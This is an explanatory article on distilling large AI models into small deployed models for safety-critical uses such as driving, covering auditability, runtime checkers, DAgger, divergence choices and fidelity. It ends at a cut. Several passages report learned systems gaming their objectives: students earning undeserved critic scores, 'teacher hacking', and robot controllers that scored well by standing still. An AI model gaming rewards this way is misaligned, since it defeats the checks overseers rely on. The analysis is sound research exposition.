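# Large AI models as trainers of small deployed models in safety-critical systems

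## What it means for a large model to train a small one

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes how engineers first train models that are too large to run on a vehicle in real time, then train smaller models to imitate them. Only the smaller models run on the company's robotaxis.

Engineers call the large model the teacher and the small one the student. Training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs is called distillation, but a teacher can also help by grading the student, simulating its environment or writing its code. In every case, engineers use the teacher only during development and deploy the student without it.

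The arrangement matters most in safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Knight's *Safety Critical Systems* lists medical devices, aircraft flight control, weapons and nuclear systems. Someone has to vouch for such a system before it enters service, and they have little basis for doing so with a large neural network because it is opaque, meaning that people cannot trace or predict its decisions by inspecting it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) applies the term "black box" both to functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and to functions that a company keeps secret. Publishing all the billions of parameters in a large model (the numbers that training adjusts) would end the secrecy but leave the model just as opaque.

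A small student model might be easier to vouch for, depending on which of at least three meanings of "auditable" people use.

### Reading, proving and testing

Sometimes they mean that a person can read the model. Rudin gives an example from American courts, where judges consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin compares it with a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. The two are equally accurate. COMPAS takes no account of how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. The three-rule model also leaves it out, but a judge who read the rules could hardly miss the omission.

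Sometimes they mean that a person can formally verify the model, that is, prove mathematically that a stated property holds for every input in a given range. This does not require anyone to understand how the model works. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) applies verification tools to a small network that picks a robot's final action. The network has two layers of 32 units, with 1,024 connections between those layers alone, and nobody had to interpret each one.

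And sometimes they mean that a person can test the model on nearly every input it could receive. Suppose a controller reads four instruments, each of which can show 100 values. That makes 100 million combinations, and a computer that tries a thousand a second finishes in about 28 hours. The testing time depends mainly on the number of possible inputs and hardly at all on the size of the model. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels, with the usual 256 levels per colour, can take about $10^{7398}$ forms, so nobody can exhaustively test even a tiny network that takes images as input. A controller with a memory is harder to test than one without, because the tester has to try sequences of readings as well as single ones.

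A small neural network may not be auditable in any of these ways. *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), shows that reading a network can fail even at tiny sizes. Some of its networks only find the position of the second-largest number in a short list. The largest of these that the researchers more or less fully understood has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding the next, which has 432, and failed. ARC's standard of understanding is strict (roughly, one should be able to work out the network's accuracy from its structure without running it on examples), and an auditor might settle for less. But a network that reads camera images in a car has vastly more than 432 parameters. It also has far too many possible inputs to test, and Corsi and colleagues report that verification tools work only on small networks with few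 inputs. Such a network could be a hundredth of its teacher's size and still be just as opaque.

### Four designs

An engineer who wants a safety-critical system to have the competence of a large model, or close to it, can choose among four basic designs.

1. The large model runs the system alone.
2. The large model runs the system behind a runtime checker, an independent component that tests each proposed action during operation and can block or replace it.
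3. The large model stays in development and trains a small model, which runs the system.
4. A small model runs the system, and its builders made it from real data or from a written specification, without a large model.

A runtime checker removes much of the need to trust the large model, so comparing the small trained model only with an unchecked large one would make the small one look too good. Aviation already has a standard for such checkers. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021) covers aircraft functions that have not gone through the usual design checks, including machine learning. A safety monitor watches the function during flight. If the function is driving the aircraft towards an unsafe state, the monitor disengages it and starts a recovery function, whose reliability the designer must demonstrate. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical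 Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says that the resulting loop "separates *capability* from *authority*", meaning that the large model performs the task while a simpler component decides whether it may continue.

Because the safety argument concerns the checker, the operator can retrain or replace the large model without making the argument again, but only under conditions worked out in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026). Suppose the checker has a 5% chance of wrongly admitting an unsafe action, and the large model tries again whenever the checker refuses. If every proposal is unsafe and the checker's errors are independent, the chance that something unsafe gets through within ten tries is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%. The paper's remedy is for the checker to work out the whole set of actions it considers safe without reference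 to the model's proposals, and to limit the chance that the set contains even one unsafe action, so that repeated tries don't increase the risk beyond that limit.

A small model trained without a teacher is also a serious alternative, though people tend to forget it. Rudin's three rules came from an algorithm that searches data for if-then patterns and uses no large model. Where that works, a teacher only adds a source of error.

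Real systems mix these designs. Waymo's student plans paths, and a separate onboard layer checks them. Corsi and colleagues keep a large model on the robot to interpret images and instructions, but it passes only a short list of numbers to the small network, which chooses the action.

### What a teacher does

The simplest way for a teacher model to train a student is to label its training data. NVIDIA's *What are the best tools for using a large reasoning AV model*, a vendor's page, recommends using the company's own 10-billion-parameter driving model this way. The model stays in a data centre and generates explanations of driving decisions, and developers train smaller in-car models on them. The same labels can train very different kinds of student. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), a large model sorted roughly 97,000 chatbot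 prompts into seven safety categories, and the students trained on its labels ranged from simple vocabulary-based models to small text generators. The students were tested on 6,361 examples whose labels did not come from the teacher. This matters because a test against the teacher's own labels measures only fidelity, which is how often the student gives the same output as the teacher, and a student with perfect fidelity repeats all of its teacher's errors.

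A teacher can also work as a critic or a simulator. It scores what the student does, and it may also generate the world the student acts in. Waymo uses large models in both roles. The student has no answer to copy, so it can find behaviour that the teacher never showed it, including behaviour that gets a high score it doesn't deserve.

The teacher can instead write a program or a set of rules for the builders to deploy. A loose example comes from neuroscience, in work that is not safety-critical. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) used a search driven by a language model to find models of a simulated zebrafish's nervous system. The search found models that predicted neural activity much better than established forecasting methods. The researchers knew the simulated fish's true wiring, so they could see that some of the models had exploited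 statistical shortcuts instead of capturing the mechanism. An engineer with a real system seldom has the true answer to compare with, and has to find such shortcuts by reading the program.

### The basic method

In its simplest form distillation works on a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes. The network computes a score $z_i$ for each class (a logit) and turns the scores into probabilities with a function known as the softmax. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, put a temperature $T$ into it:

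$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. The teacher's full set of probabilities, softened in this way, gives the soft labels that the student has to match. Where the true answers are known, the student learns from those as well, and the loss (the quantity that training makes as small as possible) mixes the two:

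$$L = \alpha\, T^2\, H\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big) + (1-\alpha)\, H\big(y, q^{(1)}\big), \qquad H(a,b) = -\sum_i a_i \ln b_i$$

$p$ stands for the teacher's probabilities, $q$ for the student's, and $y$ for the true label, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest. The superscript gives the temperature. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with most of the weight on the soft labels. A higher temperature shrinks the corrections from the soft labels by a factor of about $T^2$, and multiplying by $T^2$ restores them. After training, the student runs at $T = 1$.

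Suppose that a teacher, given a picture of a pedestrian, assigns scores of 10, 20 and 30 to "lorry", "cyclist" and "pedestrian". Ba and Caruana's *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* uses the same three scores for a related purpose. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are about 0.000000002, 0.00005 and 0.99995, which is hardly more informative than the answer "pedestrian" alone. At $T = 10$ they are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

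Suppose one student gives the same scores as the teacher, while another swaps two of them, giving lorry 20 and cyclist 10. Both are almost certain of "pedestrian", so the true-label term is the same for both, about 0.00005. The soft-label term at $T = 10$ is 0.832 for the first student, the lowest value possible with this teacher, and 0.987 for the second. Multiplying by $T^2 = 100$ makes the difference about 15.5. Training therefore lowers the second student's score for lorry, raises its score for cyclist and leaves its score for pedestrian unchanged. The student learns that this pedestrian looks more like a cyclist than like a lorry, which is information the true label doesn't contain.

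Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) compressed ensembles, groups of models that make a prediction together, into single smaller models. As Ba and Caruana explain the method, the ensemble scored a large amount of unlabelled data and a small network learned to reproduce the scores. The small network could have 1,000 times fewer parameters and was often just as accurate. They add that a perfect mimic would make the same mistakes as the original. Hinton and colleagues credited this work, added the temperature and called the result distillation. In their best-known experiment, on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 when it learned from the true labels alone and 74 when it also learned from the teacher's soft labels. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of having a teacher, because the network with 146 errors had none of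 the usual protections against memorising its training data, and soft labels provide some protection of that kind.

### Speed is not auditability

This early work aimed for models that were small and fast, not models that people could inspect. Bucila and colleagues wanted models that could run on handheld computers and hearing aids, and Hinton and colleagues wanted to serve large numbers of users quickly and with little computation. Industry's motive is still much the same. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) presents teacher-student models as a way "to optimize onboard compute".

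The two motives lead to different students. An engineer who wants speed will choose the most capable network that fits the computer and answers in time, and will probably give it the same sensors as the teacher and a similar structure. Waymo designed its onboard model to mirror the large one because distillation works better that way. An engineer who wants to audit the student has to restrict it to a few inputs with a physical meaning, such as distances to obstacles, and to a form simple enough to read or to prove things about. Such a student may also be fast, but it may lack some of the teacher's abilities.

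How much performance a small model gives up is in dispute. Rudin argues that for structured data with meaningful features, simple models usually perform about as well as complex ones, and reports a project on New York's electrical grid in which the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Rudin grants that deep learning has brought major gains for images. Where Rudin's argument holds, there is also less reason to use a teacher, because the simple model can often learn directly from the data. A teacher is most useful when a small model could represent the solution but fails to find it without help.

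Ba and Caruana showed that such cases exist. On a speech-recognition task, a network with a single main layer had an error rate of 23.1% when it learned from the original labels. A network of about the same size that learned from an ensemble of nine deeper networks had an error rate of 21.6%, slightly better than a deep network with a similar number of parameters. They thought better training methods might one day close the gap without a teacher. Their student had about 12 million parameters, far too many for anyone to read.

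## Learning from a large model's answers

Engineers choose inputs, collect the large model's answers, remove or correct the bad ones, train the small model on the resulting data, and test it. A mistake at any step can end up in the deployed model. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) documents every step for the chatbot-prompt classifiers mentioned earlier. A chatbot filter is only loosely safety-critical, but the same steps apply to a medical or driving model.

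### From inputs to test results

The training prompts came from 24 public datasets, excluding any that also appeared in the test set. Because the public test sets contained only harmful prompts and couldn't be used to count false alarms, 600 harmless prompts were also set aside. Many of these look like violations, as a question about killing a computer process does.

They tested several candidate teachers and chose Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters. It labelled all the training prompts in about eight hours on a modest graphics card. For harder tasks, engineers often collect the teacher's reasoning along with its answers. In *On-Policy Distillation*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab first trained its student on 400,000 problems with solutions written out by a larger model. The company warns that a student trained this way can pick up the teacher's style and confidence without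 its accuracy.

Cruz Filho and colleagues then filtered the teacher's labels. The teacher often failed to flag personal information, so they added that label to 1,711 prompts from a dataset in which every prompt contains it. The teacher also marked as safe some prompts from two collections that contain only harmful ones. For those prompts, they consulted a second model and then the dataset's own labels, and dropped the 90 that neither could settle. They could find these two kinds of error only because they already knew the right answers for those datasets, so any consistent errors elsewhere stayed in the training labels.

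About 68% of the training prompts were safe and only about 1,300 concerned self-harm, so a student could do well on average by calling nearly everything safe. The researchers therefore gave errors on the rarer categories more weight. This had a much larger effect than any other choice they tested. Without it, a student with about 4 million parameters blocked 26% of harmful prompts instead of 49%.

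### Hard labels, soft labels and two ways to match them

The simplest target is a hard label, the teacher's single top answer. If the teacher's answer is $\hat{y}$ and the student gives it probability $q_{\hat{y}}$, the student's loss is $-\ln q_{\hat{y}}$. Engineers must use hard labels when a company sells access to a model's answers but not its probabilities.

With soft labels, the usual measure of the distance between the teacher's probabilities $p$ and the student's $q$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which depends on the order in which one takes them:

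$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Minimising Hinton's soft-label loss is the same as minimising the forward divergence, because the two differ only by an amount that the student can't affect. Both divergences are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, but if the student is too simple to do that, minimising one produces a different student from minimising the other.

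Suppose a large driving model detects an obstacle ahead and gives probability 0.49 to passing on the left, 0.49 to passing on the right and 0.02 to driving straight on. The student can learn only two approximations, either equal probabilities for all three actions or 0.96 for the left and 0.02 for each of the others. The forward divergence is 0.32 for the equal probabilities and 1.24 for the mostly-left ones, so minimizing it produces the equal probabilities. If the car picks its actions at random with these probabilities, it drives into the obstacle a third of the time. The reverse divergence is 0.68 for the equal probabilities and 0.58 for the mostly-left ones, so minimizing it produces a car that, picking actions the same way, hits the obstacle 2% of the time.

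The reverse divergence looks safer here, but the student trained with it almost never passes on the right, which the teacher rated just as highly. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) found in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* that the best divergence depended on the task in their experiments on language models.

A language model makes such a choice at every token (a word or part of a word), from tens of thousands of possible tokens. To save storage and computation, engineers sometimes keep only the teacher's $K$ most likely tokens at each position and drop the rest of the sum. The student then gets no information about how the teacher ranked the dropped tokens. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) uses this method in some of its experiments.

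### Why copied behaviour drifts

Imitation is much harder for a model that steers a car than for one that classifies prompts, because steering changes what the car's cameras see next.

Suppose a student errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the teacher gets into. One error can take it into a situation that the teacher never got into, where its training is no guide, and it may keep making errors until the end of the run. An error at step $t$ of a run of $T$ steps can therefore spoil all the steps that follow. Adding this up over every $t$ gives roughly $\varepsilon T^2/2$ errors. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general guarantee. If each step costs between 0 and 1 and $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, then

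$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

This is a worst case, but tasks exist in which the cost really does grow with the square of the length.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Engineers train a student on the teacher's runs, then let the student act and record the situations it gets into. The teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each of them. The engineers add these examples to the earlier ones, train a new student on everything and repeat. The student thereby learns what to do after its own errors, and with enough rounds the guarantee becomes

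$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any single student of the chosen type could achieve across the situations collected in $N$ rounds. The term $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The last term doesn't grow with the length of the run.

A student that steers a car ten times a second might make one wrong decision in 10,000 ($\varepsilon = 0.0001$). If it never recovers from an error, the expected number of wrong decisions in a drive of $T$ decisions is $T-\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-\varepsilon)^t$. If it has learned to recover, and each error leads to at most five wrong decisions, the expected number is at most $5T\varepsilon$.

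| Length of drive | Student that never recovers | Student that recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds (100 decisions) | 0.5 wrong decisions | 0.05 at most |
| 100 seconds (1,000 decisions) | 48 | 0.5 at most |

When a drive is ten times as long, one student makes 96 times as many wrong decisions and the other makes ten times as many. Both could still score 99.99% when tested on recordings of the teacher's drives, so the difference would show up only in a test where the student does the driving.

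Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a kart-racing game, with a human as the teacher and a very simple student that computed the steering from a shrunken image of the track. Plain imitation didn't improve with more data, because the human's laps were all alike and none showed how to get back from the edge. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the student never fell off the track. In a Super Mario game, the teacher was a planning program that could see the game's internal state, and the student saw only features of the screen image. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so students that merely imitated it got stuck when they ran up against one. Students trained with DAgger learned to get free.

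The guarantee depends on errors being recoverable. If a single wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, $u$ is as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than for plain imitation. DAgger also requires a half-trained student to act, so a student learning to drive would need a simulator or, on a public road, someone ready to take over.

### Grading what the student writes

A language model writes one token at a time, so it can drift in the same way. On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to text: the student writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the teacher supplies its own probabilities at every position of that answer. The loss is the average divergence over the positions,

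$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|y|} D\big(p(\cdot\,|\,x,y_{<n}),\; q(\cdot\,|\,x,y_{<n})\big)\right]$$

where $y_{<n}$ is the text before position $n$ and $D$ can be either KL divergence. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues tested this on students with 77 million to 800 million parameters and a teacher with about 3 billion. Compared with the usual kinds of distillation, it improved the students 2.1 times as much on summarising, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic.

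Thinking Machines Lab uses the reverse divergence and estimates it from the token the student wrote, which gets a reward of $\ln p - \ln q$. If the student gave that token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, the reward is about −4.1. In one of the company's examples, the student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and doesn't account for melting. The teacher, which answers the question correctly, heavily penalizes the tokens where the student's reasoning goes wrong. It doesn't penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer follows from what the student had already written. The reward therefore measures how likely the teacher would have been to continue in the same way, not whether the answer is correct.

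The method takes little computation. The company started with the student trained on written-out solutions and used the method to raise its score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 60% to 70%. The company estimates that reaching 70% by training on more of the teacher's solutions would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation. But the teacher and student in that run both had 8 billion parameters, so the result gives no evidence of how far one can shrink a model.

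Fu, Huang and colleagues describe on-policy distillation as increasingly common and mention reports from the developers of Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5. The method doesn't always work, and *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies two conditions for success. The teacher and student must reason in compatible ways, and the teacher must have abilities that the student hasn't already met in training. A teacher with higher test scores doesn't necessarily have such abilities. Teachers of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters from the same family were statistically indistinguishable to a student.

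### How closely students copy

Suppose a teacher and a student are each right in 99% of cases. Their fidelity can be 100% if they fail in the same cases, but it is 98% if they fail in different ones. Nothing engineers have learned about where the teacher fails would then apply to the student. So fidelity must be very high before engineers can use evidence about the teacher to judge the student.

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, found that close agreement between student and teacher is hard to get. They measured the share of test examples on which the two had the same top answer. With a small network that reads handwritten digits, the share exceeded 99% once the student had trained on enough examples. With a larger network that sorts photographs into 100 classes, the share was far lower, even though the student had the same design and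 size as the teacher and could in principle have matched it perfectly. The training process was part of the problem, since the student disagreed with the teacher even on examples it had trained on.

Greater fidelity could also reduce accuracy. When the photograph student learned from a single network with the same design as its own, extra training images made it agree with the teacher more often but lowered its accuracy. The student had been more accurate than the teacher, and it lost that advantage by imitating the teacher more closely. When it learned from three networks combined, which were more accurate than it was, agreement and accuracy rose together.

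Later work has not closed the gap. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), students never agreed with their teachers 100% of the time, although on small datasets the students that agreed more with their teachers also gained more from them. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) reports that four teacher-student pairs had about the same level of agreement but different gains in accuracy, though it covers only two student sizes and one image dataset.

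Agreement can also arise without any copying, because two accurate models agree whenever both are right. Stanton and colleagues point out that a model with 95% accuracy must agree with an unrelated one with 75% accuracy on at least 70% of examples. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) controls for this by including a student trained without a teacher. That student's scores for network traffic resembled one of the two teachers' scores more than the other's, so the same resemblance in a distilled student would be weak evidence of copying. Compared with this baseline, distilled students picked up their own teacher's pattern of scores at some temperatures, but not at the one that gave the best accuracy.

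A student can also lose its teacher's calibration. A model is well calibrated if about 90% of the answers to which it gives 90% probability are right. A runtime checker or human operator who steps in when the model is unsure depends on good calibration. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) shows that a student can match its teacher's ranking of the answers and still be badly calibrated. Sometimes there is a simpler fix than using a teacher. In the network-traffic study, a student trained on the true labels, then corrected for confidence by adjusting a single number, recognised unfamiliar traffic as well as the distilled students did. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers should report such losses for the intended use, and that a preserved test score shouldn't count as sufficient evidence that distillation worked.

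### When a stronger teacher helps

Very small students can do well on a narrow task. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) trained small models to judge whether a spray of particles in a detector came from a top quark. They used six teachers, and with each one they trained five kinds of student of about 200,000 parameters. All 30 students beat the same model trained without a teacher, and stronger teachers helped more. When the models were set to catch half of the top quarks, the number of other sprays they rejected for each one they wrongly accepted rose by an average of 9% with the weakest teacher and 40% with the strongest.

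They also shrank one student to 2,000 parameters, and it matched a model with 2.1 million. The comparison makes the student look a little better than it is, because the large model was the weakest of the six teachers, and a student with about 200,000 parameters and a better design had already beaten the large model without any teacher. The tiny student's design includes some of the symmetries of physics, so it doesn't need to learn them. There is still no obvious way to audit it. It has more than four times as many parameters as the network that ARC failed to understand, and it reads up to 200 particles at once, far too many for exhaustive testing.

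A stronger teacher can also make a student worse. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a formula that predicts how well a student will do. They measured a model's loss on ordinary text, which is lower the better it predicts the next token. In simplified form, the student's loss is

$$L_S = L_T + g(L_T)\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

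$L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N_S$ is the student's number of parameters and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters are constants, apart from $g$, which grows as the teacher improves (and depends on how well the student would do without a teacher). The second term is the loss that the student adds by imitating imperfectly. It shrinks with a bigger student or more data, but a better teacher is harder to imitate. In a made-up example, if a better teacher lowers $L_T$ from 2.4 to 2.2 but raises the second term from 0.3 to 0.6, the student's loss rises from 2.7 to 2.8. The teacher's size doesn't appear in the formula because it affected the student's loss only through the teacher's loss.

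This may be consistent with the physics results. The physics teachers were at most about 14 times as large as their students. Those students also learned from true labels, whereas Busbridge and colleagues trained theirs only on the teacher's probabilities. The physics students could still have learned less well from a very strong teacher.

Busbridge and colleagues also worked out when distillation is worthwhile. Given enough data and computation, ordinary training always did at least as well as distillation, and it caught up sooner for smaller students. If engineers would have to train a teacher for only one student, training the student directly is a better use of the computation. Distillation makes sense when the student's training data and computation are limited and a good teacher already exists or will have other uses.

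This strengthens the case for training a safety-critical system's small model without a teacher, at least where real data are plentiful. Real data are usually scarce for the unusual situations that account for much of the remaining risk. A teacher might help most in those situations, but its answers are also hardest to check there. The scaling formula doesn't help with these cases, because it predicts average performance on text much like the training data.

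### Students that learn the teacher's flaws

A student model may get further from the correct answers even as it gets steadily closer to its teacher. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) set up an experiment in which they could measure both distances. They used a language model with 3 billion parameters as the oracle, whose answers counted as correct by definition. They first trained a teacher with 800 million parameters and a student with 250 million on some of the oracle's answers, then distilled the teacher into the student.

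On a summarising task, the student went through a fixed set of the teacher's answers 50 times. Its distance from the teacher kept falling, while its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. This is called teacher hacking. It differs from ordinary memorisation of the training data, because both distances were measured on prompts the student hadn't seen.

This effect did not appear when the teacher or the student wrote new answers throughout training, and the harm was negligible when the student went through the fixed set only one to three times. For the same number of teacher answers, one answer to each of many prompts worked better than several answers to each of a few. A developer without an oracle can watch for hacking by plotting the distance from the teacher on logarithmic axes. The distance falls along a straight line in healthy training, and it left that line when hacking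 began.

Thinking Machines Lab calls its reverse-KL reward "unhackable" because a student can score well only by producing output to which the teacher assigns a high probability. The claim is consistent with these results, in which new answers prevented the drift, but the reward does not protect against the teacher's errors.

### A large safety filter in small sizes

The chatbot classifiers give an idea of the practical effect. The category score below runs from 0 to 1 and is an average over the seven kinds of harm. It is higher when a model catches more of the prompts that belong in each category and puts fewer other prompts there.

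| Model | Parameters | Category score | False alarms on harmless prompts | Typical time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8 billion | 0.556 | 4.8% | not measured |
| Small text generator | 500 million | 0.503 | 3.8% | 128 ms |
| DistilBERT, a text classifier | 66 million | 0.500 | 10.3% | 24 ms |
| Vocabulary-based model | up to 200,000 text features | 0.529 | 25.2% | 1 ms |

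Cruz Filho and colleagues measured these times on an ordinary desktop processor. The text generator's time is for a compressed version, which had a category score of only 0.467. On prompts written to evade detection, DistilBERT scored 0.618 and the teacher 0.588, a difference that could be due to chance.

The vocabulary-based model had the best category score of any student. It is also the easiest to inspect, since it adds up a weight for each word, phrase or fragment it finds, and a person can look up the weights. But it raised a false alarm on a quarter of the harmless prompts, presumably because many of them contain the same words as harmful ones. The networks that raised the fewest false alarms on these prompts are the hardest to inspect.

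All the students got their weaknesses as well as their strengths from the teacher's labels. The teacher missed 26% of the harmful prompts, the text generator 29% and DistilBERT 23%. Only 13 of the 25,997 harmful prompts in the main training set had labels in more than one category, and the text generator never gave a prompt two labels. Every model did badly on harmful advice, which the paper attributes to a vague definition of the category. The study didn't train any students on the datasets' original labels, so it can't show how much the teacher contributed.

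### What success depends on

Distillation is most likely to work when the task is narrow. The physics student models were trained for a single task, with 1.2 million labelled examples and inputs that always took the same form. A student model in a car has to handle anything that might appear on the road, so good results on the physics task are weak evidence about how well distillation will work for driving.

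The training inputs also have to cover the operating domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. A teacher can label as many inputs as engineers give it, but someone has to find or generate them, and they have to include situations the student's own errors lead to. In Ross's kart experiments, adding more examples of the same kind helped little.

Independent test labels are the hardest of these to get, because they take human time. Thinking Machines Lab lists small models that extract clinical information from medical notes among the successes of distillation. To show that such a model is reliable, a hospital would need clinicians to label a set of notes without seeing the teacher's answers. The set would need enough notes from each group of patients to reveal poor results for some groups even when the average is good.

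Testing a student model can require many labeled cases. If the student makes no errors on $n$ independent test cases, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that it errs less than once in 10,000 cases therefore takes about 30,000 cases without an error. Showing this for a specific condition, such as night driving in fog, takes about 30,000 error-free cases from that condition.

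## Learning from a large model's judgements and simulations

Sometimes nobody can give a student the right answer. Recordings of a car suddenly cutting across three lanes are scarce, and even an expert may not know the best response. A large model can still help by simulating the event, letting the student act and scoring the result. The student then learns by reinforcement learning: it tries actions with some randomness, and training makes an action more likely if it led to a better score than usual. A common form of the update is

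$$\Delta\theta=\eta\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta \ln q_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters, $\eta$ for a small step size and $q_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ for the probability that the student takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The advantage $A_t$ is the score that followed the action minus the average score from that situation.

Suppose a student brakes gently half the time and hard half the time, and the critic, the model that does the scoring, gives gentle braking 0.8 and hard braking 0.2. The average is 0.5, so the advantage is 0.3 for gentle braking and −0.3 for hard braking, and the student learns to brake gently. If the simulated brakes are too good or the critic gives too much weight to comfort, the student will learn this even though gentle braking might cause a crash on a real road.

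### Waymo's Simulator and Critic

Waymo trains its driving model, the Driver, in two loops. In the inner loop, the Driver acts in a Simulator and learns from rewards and penalties. The simulated traffic reacts to what the Driver does, unlike traffic in a replayed recording. In the outer loop, a Critic searches the fleet's logs from real roads for poor driving, and Waymo generates better behaviour for those events and trains the Driver on it. The Critic then checks in the Simulator that the fault is fixed in the new Driver, which also goes through a safety review before release.

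The Critic examines the millions of miles the fleet drives each week, and tens of billions of simulated miles. Waymo tunes it to detect unsafe, illegal and uncomfortable driving. The large versions of the Critic and Simulator are too slow for this volume, so Waymo distils them into small ones, as it does with the Driver. The small versions may add errors of their own.

Waymo simulates rare cases with a generative world model, which produces the camera images and lidar (laser distance) readings that a car would receive. Engineers can change the weather with a text prompt, rearrange the traffic, or replay a real drive with a different decision to see whether the car needed to give way. Waymo built the model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a vast collection of videos, so it can also generate scenes that the fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac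 or an elephant in the road. But engineers have no real recordings of such scenes to compare with the simulations. Videos of floods also provide much better information about how water looks than about how a car's brakes behave in it.

### Rewards that people can read

Critics often compare images with text. A model called CLIP scores how well a camera image matches a sentence, and that score becomes the reward. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) uses contrasting descriptions of safe and unsafe scenes, and combines the result with information about the vehicle's state. It computes rewards separately from the student's practice, so the scoring model can be slow. Nobody can tell from CLIP's parameters why one scene got a higher reward than another.

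A large language model can instead write the reward as a short program. Ma and colleagues showed this in 2023 with Eureka, which used GPT-4. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, explains that the model reads the simulator's source code and a description of the task, then writes several reward functions. A small controller trains on each, and the model uses a summary of the training statistics to improve the best ones. Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. A follow-up, DrEureka, also automated domain randomisation, which varies properties such as friction and weight during training so that the controller can cope with a real robot.

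Later systems have extended the idea. Eurekaverse has a language model write increasingly difficult practice environments, and a real robot learned parkour this way. *EvoNav* (2026) applies the method to robots that have to find their way around. It starts from a reward of roughly this form (the numbers are made up):

$$r = 100\,[\text{reached the goal}] - 100\,[\text{collision}] - \text{distance to the goal}$$

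In the later stages, the language model receives separate performance measures after each round of training and adjusts the code to fix particular weaknesses. Training a controller for every candidate takes a lot of computation. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids this by having the model revise its code after every trial, but peak performance is somewhat lower.

A person who reads the formula above can see that it has no penalty for passing five centimetres from someone's foot, and can add one. With a learned critic, they would have to find the gap by testing. Even when the reward is readable, the controller trained on it may be an opaque network. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) points out that reward code also needs variables to refer to. A simulator can supply a robot's joint angles, but no simple variable records whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb.

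Readable rewards can also be wrong. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained controllers for a four-legged robot in nine versions of a simulator and ranked the versions by the reward already in the training code. Two versions came third and fourth because their controllers stood still and never fell. Singh noticed this and wrote a new score that gives 0.069 for standing still and 0.942 for a good walking controller.

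### Too much optimisation

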